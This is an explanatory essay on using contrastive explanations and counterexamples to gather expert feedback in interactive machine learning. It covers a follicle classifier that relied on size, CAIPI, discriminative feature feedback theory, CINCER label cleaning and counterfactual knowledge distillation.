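# Contrastive and counterexample-based explanations as a way to collect feedback from domain experts

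## What a contrastive explanation is and how an annotator can answer it

A contrastive explanation shows why a machine-learning model gave one answer rather than another. It pairs the case with either a similar case that the model treats differently or a copy altered just enough to change the answer. An annotator, a person who supplies the information a model learns from, can respond by rejecting the model's reason, correcting a label, naming the difference that matters or editing the case. Developers can then retrain the model on this response. In plain labelling, the usual alternative, the annotator sees a case and gives only its class or score. How the two methods compare matters most when the annotators are domain experts, such as physicians, who have trained knowledge of a subject but may not know machine learning and have little time.

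### A classifier that goes by size

To test whether a chemical harms the ovaries, toxicologists count follicles, the small structures that each hold an egg cell, in tissue from the offspring of treated and untreated rats. They count primordial follicles, which have a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, separately from growing follicles, which have at least one more layer. Counting by hand is slow and takes trained staff, so machine-learning researchers in Berlin and the chemical company BASF tried to automate it. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) began with a model that scored well on test images. Heatmaps, which colour the pixels that support an answer, did not highlight the cell layers or show what the model used instead. The team then trained a classifier on cropped images of follicles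 and used a program to generate altered copies that would change its answer. The program made follicles bigger to change the answer from primordial to growing.

Size is a spurious feature here because it is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this correlation as naturally occurring. It is strong enough that a rule using only size would correctly classify 82% of the 1,507 follicles in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), a figure calculated from the counts given in that paper.

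Correct labels do little to stop a model from relying on size instead of layers. If the model classifies a large growing follicle as growing, the annotator will agree, but this does not show whether the model counted layers or measured the diameter, because both rules give the same label. If it measured the diameter, it was right for the wrong reasons, meaning that its answer was correct but relied on a spurious feature. Test images from the same source do not help, because size and class are correlated there too. The two rules give different labels only for the exceptions, which are large primordial follicles and small growing ones. Even for these, a corrected label records that the model made a mistake but does not explain why.

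Some data sets contain no exceptions. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, used one such set of 5×5-pixel images in four colours. An image counts as positive if its four corners share a colour, or if the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. Every image in the set obeys both rules or neither. Even if an annotator labelled every image correctly, the labels would fit both rules equally well.

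### "Why P rather than Q?"

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out that many why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is the alternative. He also pointed out that the foil changes what counts as an answer. In one of his examples, Smith has paresis, a late consequence of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. If both had it, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis but doesn't explain why he has paresis and Jones does not. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q.

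If asked why a follicle is growing rather than primordial, a pathologist points to the second layer of cells. The round membrane and central nucleus make it recognisable as a follicle, but both kinds have them, so they don't answer this question. They would be a good answer to "why a follicle rather than ordinary tissue?"

In machine learning, a counterfactual is a copy of a case, altered as little as possible to change the model's output. (Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses the word slightly differently, for the hypothetical situation in which the cause did not occur.) The obvious way to make one is to adjust the pixels step by step to raise the model's score for the other class until its answer flips, but the result can look identical to the original, because many models flip on changes too small for a person to see. Bender and colleagues therefore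 searched inside a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, so that each step gave another plausible follicle. They also continued after the answer flipped, until the classifier's confidence in the new class reached 0.8, because a copy exactly on the boundary between two classes would barely move that boundary in later training.

The contrast can also be a stored case. Lipton argued that we would ideally compare Smith with himself had he not fallen ill, and that we use Jones as a stand-in because we cannot observe the Smith who stayed well. A stored case is a stand-in like Jones: it is real and somebody may already have labelled it, but it usually differs from the case at hand in several ways at once, and the annotator has to work out which difference matters. A generated case is an attempt to construct the Smith who stayed well. It can differ in a single respect,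 but it never existed and may be unlike anything that occurs in nature.

A counterexample is a case that conflicts with a label, a rule or a reason under review, and it can be stored or generated. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system named FRANK that uses stored counterexamples. When a user's new label seems to contradict an earlier one, FRANK shows the earlier, very similar case and asks the user to reconsider. The enlarged primordial follicle is a generated counterexample to the rule that big follicles are growing ones, because it still has one layer of cells.

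### The loop and the forms of reply

The surrounding procedure is called explanatory interactive learning, and its steps are fairly settled. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides it into four modules: Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise. The program selects a case, often one on which the model is uncertain, and shows the annotator the model's answer and an explanation. The annotator replies to both. The program converts the reply into something a model can learn from, retrains the model, and repeats the loop until the budget for questions runs out or the model is good enough. The procedure extends active learning, an older method with the same loop but no explanations, in which the annotator receives cases and returns labels.

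The six methods that Friedrich and colleagues compare all explain by highlighting parts of the input, but a contrastive explanation fits the second module just as well. An annotator can answer such an explanation in four main ways.

| Reply | Example | What the model can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the contrast | The program enlarges a primordial follicle and the classifier's answer flips to "growing". The toxicologist rejects the change as irrelevant. | The enlarged copy, with the label "primordial" |
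| Relabel one or both cases | A physician sees two nearly identical patients to whom she gave different diagnoses, and changes the older one. | The corrected label |
| Name the difference | A pathologist keeps both labels and explains that one follicle has a further ring of cells. | A feature that should decide between cases like these |
| Edit the case | An annotator rewrites a favourable film review, in as few words as possible, so that it becomes unfavourable. | Two near-identical texts with opposite labels |

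Accepting or rejecting takes the least effort from the expert, who does not have to put the error into words. For the follicles, Bender and colleagues built a web page that shows the original and the altered copy above two buttons. Accepting means that the alteration really did change the class. The copy then enters the training data under its new class, or under the old one if the expert rejects it.

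When an expert names the difference between two similar cases, they provide a discriminative feature, which is their reason for putting the cases in different classes. Dix and colleagues sketch a possible exchange in which the user classifies case X, the system brings up a similar case Y from another class, and the user answers, "but in X property A is much larger than in Y". The system may then look for a third case in which A is even larger, to draw out a second property. There is no standard way to train on such an answer. Splitting it into "X because of A" and "Y because of not A" loses part of what the expert conveyed, as Dix and colleagues point out, because a person comparing two cases leaves out whatever they share.

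Editing takes the most work, and its difficulty depends heavily on the material. Rewriting a sentence is easy, but few toxicologists could paint a convincing second layer of cells into a micrograph. Bender and colleagues note that work on training with counterfactuals has so far mostly concerned text, where people often wrote the altered versions by hand.

Whatever the form, a reply has to reach the model by some route. It can become data, as in the right-hand column of the table: new or corrected examples join the training set and the training procedure stays as it was. Or it can become a constraint. Friedrich and colleagues write the usual version as a sum of two errors,

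$$L_{\text{pred}}(f(X), y) + \lambda \, L_{\text{exp}}(\text{model's explanation}, \text{annotator's explanation}),$$

where $f(X)$ is the model's prediction for the input $X$, $y$ is the correct label and $\lambda$ sets how much the second error counts. The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises wrong reasons, for instance by adding a cost whenever the model's answer depends on pixels that the annotator has marked as irrelevant. This needs access to the model's internals, which new examples do not. Both routes are still current: *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) divides the field in the same way.

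### CAIPI

Correcting a model's reasons is an older idea than the general loop. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) traces it to EluciDebug, a program that sorted email, showed users which words it relied on and let them raise or lower each word's weight. This worked because EluciDebug used a very simple classifier, whose weights a person can read. CAIPI (Teso and Kersting, 2019) was the first method to take such corrections for any classifier and with any technique for explaining single answers. Teso and Kersting chose LIME, which varies the input around one case, records how the answer changes and fits a small, readable model to the result. The user sees the handful of words or image regions that weigh most.

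CAIPI distinguishes three outcomes. If the answer and the explanation are both right, the annotator does nothing. If the answer is wrong, the annotator supplies the correct label, as in active learning, and CAIPI does not use the explanation. Teso and Kersting treat the reason as necessarily wrong in that case, which seems too strong, since a model could use the right feature but put the decision boundary in the wrong place. The third outcome, which is new, is a right answer for the wrong reasons. The annotator then marks the parts of the explanation that should not matter.

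For each marked feature, CAIPI generates $c$ counterexamples, where $c$ is a number the developer picks. Each counterexample is a copy of the case with only that feature changed, either to a random value, some other fixed value, or a value from another training case of the same class. All copies keep the original label. Two marked features and $c = 3$ give six new examples.

A small calculation shows why this works. Suppose a program measures two features of every follicle. $L$ is 1 if the follicle has a second layer of cells and −1 if it does not, and $S$ is its size, from −1 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. The classifier computes $w_1 L + w_2 S$ and outputs "growing" when the sum is positive. It is trained on one large growing follicle (1, 1) and one small primordial follicle (−1, −1). A common training method, called maximum-margin, finds the smallest weights, measured by $w_1^2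 + w_2^2$, that give every growing follicle a score of at least 1 and every primordial one a score of at most −1. Here both weights are 0.5. The classifier labels both follicles correctly, and the explanation lists layers and size as equally important. But a small growing follicle (1, −1) scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the classifier cannot classify it.

The expert now marks size as irrelevant. CAIPI copies the large growing follicle three times with random sizes, say −0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, and labels each copy "growing". The old weights give these copies scores of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.55, all below the required 1. The smallest weights that satisfy every example are now $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. Any weight on size, positive or negative, would pull at least one of the growing examples below 1 unless the weight on layers increased to compensate. The small growing follicle now scores 1, so the classifier labels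 it correctly even though it was not in the training data. The method works because a feature that varies at random while the label stays the same is no longer useful for predicting the label, though with real data the effect is only approximate.

The calculation assumes that size is a column in a table, which an expert can strike out, but a photograph has no such column. LIME highlights regions of a picture, and size is not a region, so a CAIPI user looking at follicles might have nothing to mark. Rejecting the enlarged copy avoids this problem and produces the same kind of training example, with the size changed and the label kept. Unlike a contrastive explanation, CAIPI shows its users highlights, and the contrast appears only afterwards, in the data that the program builds from their reply.

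Teso and Kersting tried the method on pictures of clothing to which they had added small grey patches. The shade of each patch indicated the class in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test images correctly. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and five raised it to 86%, about the same as the 85% achieved with a penalty on the model's reasons. On the colour puzzle, the corrections moved one type of linear classifier towards whichever rule they supported. They had little effect on another type, which tends to spread its weights over many features and so could not learn a rule that needs only a few.

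All of these corrections came from a simulated annotator, a program that stands in for a person and here gave complete, error-free feedback based on known correct answers. Most later work did the same or nearly the same. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) observes that research on these methods has mostly studied algorithms rather than people. Teso and Kersting did question 17 students, but the students only watched a model learn. Each student went through three sessions, and the model gave the same answers in all three. After the session without explanations, 35% believed that the model had found the correct rule, compared with 65% after the session in which explanations settled on the correct rule and 12% after the one in which they never did. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues followed up in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*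 (2020) with a redesigned survey of 106 people. They also had a plant biologist correct a model that had been diagnosing leaf disease from the jelly under the leaf, and they used the penalty rather than the counterexamples for her corrections.

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, a longer version of the paper, Teso and Kersting (2018) warn that a model's early explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the annotator's attention to the wrong things. They suggest showing explanations only after some rounds of ordinary labelling.

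Later work showed that the method needs a lot of feedback. Friedrich and colleagues compared CAIPI's counterexamples with five penalty- and reward-based methods on handwritten digits with a similar planted patch. With complete corrections, the counterexamples raised accuracy from 79% to 99%, as good as nearly any other method. But they needed more corrections than any of the others, while one of the penalty-based methods needed only a few dozen. When the simulated annotator marked only part of the patch, the gain shrank from 20 percentage points to about 7, while that same penalty-based method lost almost nothing. This is because CAIPI adds altered copies to the training set. The original images stay there with their patches intact, and a copy made from an incomplete correction still contains the part that the annotator missed.

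## What theory says a contrast adds to a label

A label that picks one of $C$ classes carries at most $\log_2 C$ bits of information, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) gets this figure from the fact that $k$ bits can encode $2^k$ different messages, so $C$ possible labels take $\log_2 C$ bits. A diagnosis of "ill" or "healthy" carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight diseases carries at most three. A contrast can carry more because it also gives information about which difference between two cases matters, and this can rule out many candidate rules at once.

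### Counting the rules that remain

Suppose a physician records five yes/no findings, A to E, for every patient, and the diagnosis is positive exactly when one particular finding is present. A model learning this rule starts with five candidates. The first patient has A, B and C but not D or E, and the physician labels the case positive. That eliminates D and E and leaves three candidates. The second case is identical except that A is absent, and the physician labels it negative. B and C are still present, so this label eliminates both and leaves only A.

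The altered copy has a yes/no label like any other case, so how much information it adds depends on who chose the alteration. If a program removes A without knowing the rule, there is a one in three chance that the label changes. Otherwise the copy stays positive, which eliminates only A. On average, the physician's reply provides 0.92 bits. If the physician chooses which finding to remove so that the diagnosis changes, the choice always identifies the rule and provides $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Accepting or rejecting a contrast that the model generated has the same one-bit limit as a two-class label. When the expert edits a case or names the difference, the limit rises with the number of features the expert could have chosen.

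*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that a single binary label can provide many bits, because it may leave only one of $m$ candidate rules. Such labels are rare, however, so the average label provides far less. For example, if there are 1,024 equally likely candidates and only one would classify a case as positive, a positive label provides ten bits, but the chance of getting one is 1 in 1,024, and the average over both labels is about 0.01 bits.

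If the model picks good cases, each plain label can rule out roughly half the candidate findings, so at most three labels are needed to find the deciding one among five, and ten among a thousand. A physician who names the finding needs one reply in either case. If naming takes four times as long as labelling, it is slower with five findings and faster with a thousand. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a general comparison of annotation types. Richer annotations cost more to collect, and in theory they are the better choice when examples are few, while plain labels are better when data are plentiful.

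### How good the contrast has to be

The gain can be much larger for rules that need several findings at once, such as "positive if A, C and D are all present". With $m$ findings, a learner that receives only labels needs $m$ questions in the worst case. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows that one question is enough if the learner also receives the nearest case with the opposite label. The learner asks about a patient with no findings, who is negative, and receives the nearest positive patient, who has exactly the required findings.

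This works only because the learner knows how the contrast was chosen and can discard any rule under which a closer contrast would have existed. If the contrast only has to be some opposite case within a distance that the learner sets, the number of questions grows with $\log m$. The advantage also disappears when Mansouri and colleagues add one more clinical finding, which reverses the diagnosis whenever it is present. The nearest opposite case can then always be the same patient with that finding switched, so the learner again needs $m$ questions.

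Nobody can reliably supply the nearest case from the other class. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows the contrast to miss its ideal position, with a smaller miss when the original case is closer to the boundary between the classes. For a simple cut-off, such as a threshold on a blood test, the number of questions needed with labels alone grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the user will tolerate. With ideal contrasts, one question is enough. With imperfect contrasts, the number grows with $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, provided that the miss shrinks faster than the distance to the boundary. For an error of one in a million, the first expression is about 20 and the second about 4, though these are rates of growth and not counts of questions. When the size of the miss is random, the error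 after a fixed number of questions is usually small but occasionally very large.

### A teacher who picks the contrasts

In these models the contrast follows a fixed rule, but in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) a helpful teacher chooses it. The teacher knows the correct classification rule and how the learner picks its questions. In each round the learner asks for the label of one case. The teacher gives it, along with a second labelled case from a permitted set, such as similar cases of the other class or dissimilar cases of the same class. The learner discards every candidate rule that misclassifies either case, and the rounds continue until one rule is left.

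An ideal teacher with a free choice of contrasts needs at most twice as many examples as a teacher who picks every case, including the learner's questions. A learner without a teacher may need more by a factor of $\log|H|$, where $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules. But finding the ideal sequence of contrasts is computationally hard, so Wang and colleagues study a greedy teacher, who always picks the permitted contrast that eliminates the most candidates. Their main guarantee covers learners that try to halve the candidates with each question. Such a learner needs at most

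$$\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon} \cdot O(\log^2 |H|) \cdot \mathrm{OPT}$$

examples. OPT is the number needed with the ideal teacher, $\alpha$ measures how much the limits on permitted contrasts cost, and $\epsilon$ depends on how the cases divide the candidates.

The formula limits how badly the greedy teacher can do but does not guarantee an improvement. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which the learner needs more examples with the greedy teacher than alone. In their simulations with insect images, contrasts from a very small permitted set usually made things worse, because they mostly repeated what the learner had already learned from its own question. A larger set that included both similar and dissimilar cases helped considerably.

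The two learners use the contrast differently, which explains why this seems to contradict the result that the nearest contrast is best. Wang's learner only checks its candidates against two labelled cases, while Mansouri's also uses the fact that no closer case has the other label. Methods that add the contrast to the training set as one more example, such as CAIPI and the follicle system, make no explicit use of that fact either.

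Few experts could do what Wang's teacher does, because that teacher has to know which candidates the learner is still considering. Experts would find it more natural to explain why two cases differ.

### Learning from discriminative feature feedback

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, turned that task into a formal protocol. Suppose a learner is sorting animals into mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, and the next animal is a seahorse. The learner predicts "mammal" and points to a stored case, a horse, as its reason. If the prediction were right, the teacher would do nothing. Because it is wrong, the teacher corrects the label to "fish" and names "lives in water" as a feature that separates the seahorse from the horse. Some mammals live in water too, but the feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses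 from a group of mammals that includes horses.

The guarantee assumes that all cases fall into $m$ groups, which the learner does not know, and that every case in a group has the same label. It also assumes that for any two groups with different labels, some yes/no feature is true of every case in one and false of every case in the other, and that the teacher names such a feature. Any decision tree with $m$ leaves meets these conditions, because the paths to any two leaves split at some question, and the answer is yes for every case in one leaf and no for every case in the other.

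The learner keeps a list of rules, each with a stored case, its label and some conditions. When a new case meets the conditions of a rule, the learner predicts that rule's label and shows the stored case. If the prediction is wrong, the learner adds the absence of the named feature to the rule's conditions, so the rule no longer covers cases like the new one. If no rule applies, the learner falls back on the first case it saw. If that prediction is wrong, it starts a new rule from the new case, with the named feature as the first condition.

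This learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes. Each mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, so we can bound the mistakes by counting conditions. A rule covers the whole group of its stored case, so no group gets a second rule and there are at most $m$ rules. Each rule starts with one condition and gains at most one for every other group, so it has at most $m$ conditions. With ten groups, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes no matter how many cases it sees, even if there are infinitely many features. If the teacher uses only $k$ different features, the learner also makes at most $km$ mistakes.

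Labels alone cannot match this independence from the number of features. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) in effect extends the five-findings example to infinitely many findings, one of which decides the label. The learner predicts "negative", pointing to a stored case with no findings, until it makes its first mistake. The teacher then names the deciding finding, and the learner never errs again. With labels alone, an opponent who chooses the cases can force a mistake in every round.

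Dasgupta and colleagues tried their algorithm on a data set of 101 animals with seven classes and 21 features. A simulated teacher picked a separating feature at random after each mistake. In the run they report, the learner made 14 mistakes before classifying every animal correctly, and ended with eight rules and a default. The run illustrates the algorithm but includes no comparison with plain labels.

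A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, objected that the method shifts all the work of building the model to the user. After the authors replied, the reviewer still found the learner too passive but agreed that this feedback is not much harder to give than labels. In practice, people building expert systems have asked experts for such features using an older method called ripple-down rules.

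### "X differs from Y because of A"

Dix and colleagues warn against splitting such a comparison into two separate explanations, and an example shows why. Suppose a disease requires both a fever and a cough. Patient X has both, and patient Y has only the cough. A physician asked why only X has the disease answers "because X has a fever" and doesn't mention the cough, which both patients have. On its own, "X is ill because of the fever" suggests that a fever is enough, and a model trained on it could wrongly diagnose a patient who has a fever but no cough. The comparison supports the narrower claim that fever determines who has the disease among patients who otherwise resemble X and Y.

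In the animal experiment, for example, the simulated teacher separated a hawk from a frog by the hawk's two legs, and the learner turned this into the rule that two-legged animals are birds. That rule would also classify the girl in the data set as a bird. The final list classifies her correctly only because an earlier rule assigns animals that give milk to the mammals. When Dasgupta and colleagues' algorithm amends an existing rule, it uses the feature as a contrast, because the feature only narrows a rule about the stored case. When it starts a new rule, it treats the feature as sufficient and may need further mistakes to find the missing conditions.

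A system that splits the comparison can still look up what patients X and Y have in common, as long as it stores both cases and the reply together. It is harder to learn from "A is much larger in X than in Y", because this gives a direction but no cut-off. For decision trees, Dix and colleagues suggest requiring a question about A somewhere on the path that leads to X. For neural networks, they suggest generating extra cases around the example and labelling them by the expert's criterion. They offer these as starting points and report no experiments.

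### What the guarantees ask of an expert

An expert cannot always name a single feature. Suppose a diagnosis is positive when at least three of five findings are present. If the five findings are the only features, each combination of three present findings needs its own group, and so does each combination of three absent ones. That makes 20 groups and a limit of 400 mistakes. But five yes/no findings allow only 32 different patients, so the expert could label them all. Dasgupta and colleagues answer this kind of problem by noting that a combination of features can count as one feature, since adding features does not raise the limit. If the expert names "at least three findings", two groups are enough and the limit falls to four. But the expert has then stated the entire rule, which leaves little to learn.

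The learner must also be able to check the feature in every new case. A pathologist can point to a second layer of cells, but a classifier that receives only pixels has no input for it. Dix and colleagues distinguish features that are present in the model's data from features that are missing from it. If a physician says "irregular heart rhythm" about a recording that the model also receives, developers can train a separate classifier to detect it. If the physician mentions a grey pallor seen at the bedside that nobody recorded, the model cannot use it until someone adds it to the data as a new input.

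The original guarantee also requires a teacher who never errs. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) relaxed this in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* by allowing up to $k$ exceptions, cases on which the teacher's reply may be arbitrary. An exception can be a mistake by the teacher or an animal that does not fit simple rules, such as the platypus. Giving every exception its own group does not work, because the other groups then have to split too, and even a single group can become more groups than there are features. Their algorithm changes a rule only after enough cases support a feature. They still assume that the teacher names the same feature whenever the same two groups come up. An expert who gives different reasons for the same two groups breaks this assumption unless the groups are split further, which raises $m$ and therefore the number of possible mistakes.

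*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) presents a simpler remedy, which is to delete any rule that collects $m$ conditions, since no rule can grow that long without an exception. With $m$ groups and $k$ exceptions, the new algorithm makes at most $m(m-1) + mk$ mistakes. For ten groups and five exceptions this comes to 140, compared with 915 for the 2020 algorithm when all the exceptions may involve the same feature. The formula also shows roughly how much an unreliable feature detector could raise the limit. If a program misreads "irregular heart rhythm" in 50 of 1,000 patients and each misreading acts as an exception, the limit for ten groups rises from 90 mistakes to 590, which is a very weak guarantee.

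Errors in feature feedback can cause more mistakes than errors in labels. Bar Oz and colleagues show that if a learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect teacher, $k$ flawed replies can raise the limit to $(k+1)d + k$, and that no algorithm can do much better for every kind of teacher. With plain labels, each wrong label eventually adds only about one mistake, although $d$ itself may be far larger or infinite. In their worst case, which is artificial, the learner needs $d$ different features about the same stored case to work out the rule, and fewer reveal nothing. In the model with $m$ groups, Sabato's algorithm limits the mistakes added by each exception to $m$. Still, the worst case from Bar Oz and colleagues illustrates a risk that plain labelling does not have. If a stored case has the wrong label, the learner can keep offering it as a reason, and the expert's replies about it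 are wasted.

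## Experiments with simulated annotators

CINCER is a method for finding stored cases with wrong labels, so that an annotator can correct them before they mislead the model again. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021) tested it with a simulated annotator in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*. A simulated annotator can answer thousands of questions at almost no cost, and because the researchers know the right answers in advance, they can count how many errors a method finds. But the program gives the same answer whatever contrast appears next to the case, so such experiments can show that a certain kind of feedback is useful to a model but not that a contrast helps a person to give it.

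### Challenging a label with a stored case

CINCER is meant for data that arrive one case at a time with labels that may be wrong. In a citizen-science project, for example, volunteers might label photographs while a trained researcher checks the doubtful ones. Skeptical learning, an older method that has also had a field trial, has people check a new label when the model predicts a different one, but it never rechecks old labels. An error that gets past the check, or that was in the data from the start, is therefore never corrected, and similar errors may then go unchecked because they match what the model has learned.

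CINCER decides whether to question a new label by calculating a margin,

$$\mu = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\tilde{y} \mid x),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class that the model thinks most likely for case $x$ and $\tilde{y}$ is the annotator's label. Suppose a model sorts images into primordial follicles, growing follicles and other tissue. It gives one image a probability of 0.85 for "primordial", 0.10 for "other tissue" and 0.05 for "growing", but the annotator has labelled it "growing". The margin is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. This exceeds the threshold, which Teso and colleagues set at 0.2, so CINCER questions the label. The threshold is fairly low. With only two classes, it leads to a question whenever the annotator contradicts a model that is more than 60% confident. If the label and the prediction agree, the margin is zero, so CINCER never questions a new label that is wrong in the same way as the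 model.

Together with the questioned case, CINCER shows a counterexample from the training set, and the annotator can relabel either case or both. Teso and colleagues set three requirements for this counterexample:

- It should be contrastive, meaning that it explains why the model doubts the new label.
- It should be influential, so that correcting it, if its label is wrong, improves the model as much as possible.
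- It should be pertinent, meaning that the annotator can see what it has to do with the new case.

To meet the last requirement, CINCER considers only stored cases whose label matches the model's prediction. In the example, the annotator would see a stored follicle labelled "primordial". If that label is right, the new label is probably wrong and needs correcting. If the stored label is wrong, it may have caused the model to flag the new label, which may be correct.

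### Choosing the counterexample

CINCER finds contrastive cases with influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates, without retraining, how a model's parameters would change if one training case counted slightly less. The most direct method would be to delete each stored case in turn, retrain the model, and see which deletion most increases the probability of the questioned label. With 1,000 stored cases, this would take 1,000 rounds of training for every question.

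The calculation compares the directions in which two cases pull the model. Training on a case moves the parameters in whatever direction makes its label more probable. If the new case and a stored case pull in opposite directions, then the stored case is part of the reason why the model doubts the new label. CINCER chooses the stored case $z_k$ that maximises

$$-\nabla \ell(\tilde{z}_t)^{\top} F^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(z_k),$$

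where $\tilde{z}_t$ is the new case with its label, $\ell$ is the model's error on a case and $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of that error, which points directly against the pull. The matrix $F$ adjusts for the fact that the model's answers are more sensitive to some parameters than to others. To see how this works, take a model with two parameters and ignore $F$. If the new case pulls the parameters by (1, 0), a stored case that pulls by (−2, 0) scores 2, one that pulls by (0, 3) scores 0, and one that pulls by (1, 0) scores −1. CINCER would show the first of these.

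This formula satisfies the first two requirements. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Teso and colleagues prove that, for such models, the stored case that most lowers the probability of the questioned label is also the most influential by the standard definition.

Standard influence functions use the Hessian instead of $F$. The Hessian is a matrix that describes how the training error curves as the parameters change. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the error curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks rarely reach one, partly because developers often stop training early, and wrong labels distort the curvature further. If the error curves downwards in some directions, the ranking of the stored cases becomes unstable. Teso and colleagues tried several standard remedies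 without success, then replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which they calculate from products of gradients. This matrix contains much of the same information and never has negative curvature. Because the full matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, it is far too large for most networks, so they calculate it only for the last layer. In their tests, the Fisher versions generally found more mislabelled cases among their top five or ten choices than the standard estimate did.

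The most influential case may look nothing like the new one. A mislabeled outlier can distort the model's answers to many dissimilar cases, and an annotator may not understand why it is shown. Teso and colleagues suggest restricting the search to similar-looking cases but did not do so in their experiments. They expect a motivated annotator to correct an obvious error whether or not it resembles the new case.

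### What CINCER found, and for how much work

The experiments used five public data sets: census records, breast cancer measurements, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Teso and colleagues changed 20% of the training labels at random and repeated each experiment five times with different errors. The models started with 100 labelled cases, or 500 for the newsgroup posts, and 20% of these labels were also wrong. The main comparison tested CINCER against skeptical learning and against a variant that deletes the counterexample whenever the annotator confirms the new label.

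CINCER corrected between 33% and 80% more labels than these two methods, and the resulting models classified the test cases more accurately. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the others. Both cases were correctly labelled in only about 5% of its questions. Roughly a third of the corrections were to stored cases, which skeptical learning does not check.

All methods asked roughly the same number of questions, for example 37 for the digits and 21 for the breast cancer data. But each CINCER question shows two cases and skeptical learning shows one, so for the digits the annotator had to check 74 images instead of 37. CINCER found 1.5 times as many errors but showed twice as many cases, so it found a quarter fewer errors per case. A pair may take less than twice as long to check as a single case, so this does not prove that CINCER wastes the annotator's time. Skeptical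 learning also could not have used the extra checks on stored cases. Still, equal numbers of questions do not mean equal effort, so it would have been fairer to let skeptical learning ask more questions, or to have the annotator recheck the same number of stored cases chosen at random.

Another experiment does keep the effort equal. Teso and colleagues compared CINCER with a version that shows the stored case most similar to the new one, so the annotator sees two cases per question in both versions. CINCER led to better models on every data set. On the census records both versions corrected the same number of labels, but CINCER still produced the better model, presumably because it had corrected errors that mattered more. This is good evidence that influence is better than similarity for choosing which stored labels to check.

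The results may be weaker with real experts, whose mistakes are rarely random. When errors are random and affect one label in five, most of the stored cases around a new case are labeled correctly, so a wrong label conflicts with them. But if a technician consistently labels small growing follicles as primordial, the stored cases have the same wrong label as each new error, the model learns the mistake, and the margin stays near zero. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors affect whole groups of cases and propose correcting several counterexamples at once, but they did not test this.

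The simulated annotator also did not use the contrast, and returned the correct label for both cases regardless. Seeing the stored case might help a human annotator notice an error, or might lead them to wrongly change a correct label to make the two agree. The experiments therefore support CINCER as a way of choosing which labels to recheck, but they do not test the requirement that the counterexample be pertinent, because pertinence matters only to a person.

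### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

The method that Bender and colleagues developed for the follicles in 2023 generates a new image instead of retrieving a stored one. It is called counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, because it transfers a teacher's knowledge to a "student", the model that needs correcting. The teacher can be a person or a program. One round works as follows:

1. For each image in the data, the program chooses a class other than the current one and alters the image until the student's answer changes to that class.
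2. The teacher compares the original with the altered copy and decides whether the feature that really determines the class has changed.
3. The program adds altered copies to the training data with the labels that follow from the teacher's decisions.
4. The student trains on the enlarged data, and the program checks whether its new counterfactuals are better.

Bender and colleagues call a copy a true counterfactual if the class feature changed and a false counterfactual if only a spurious feature changed. False counterfactuals keep their original label.

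Descriptions of the third step differ. In the 2023 version, both kinds of copy enter the training data. Bender and colleagues describe the same procedure in the main text of their October 2025 paper, but the pseudocode adds only false counterfactuals. Their description of the simulated teacher matches the pseudocode, because the teacher discards any copy on which it agrees with the student. In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025), which applies CFKD to data with one rare class, the teacher gives every copy its correct label. Members of the team state in two further papers from 2026 that they discard true counterfactuals.

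The follicle data show why discarding true counterfactuals can make sense. They contain 776 small primordial follicles and 459 large growing ones, which follow the size rule, but only 155 large primordial and 117 small growing ones, which break it. When the program enlarges a small primordial follicle without adding a layer, the copy joins the group of only 155 large primordial follicles. If the program also adds a layer, the copy joins the 459 large growing follicles and makes size look even more reliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender's April 2026 re-evaluation of CFKD, reports that true counterfactuals typically fall into groups that already have many members.

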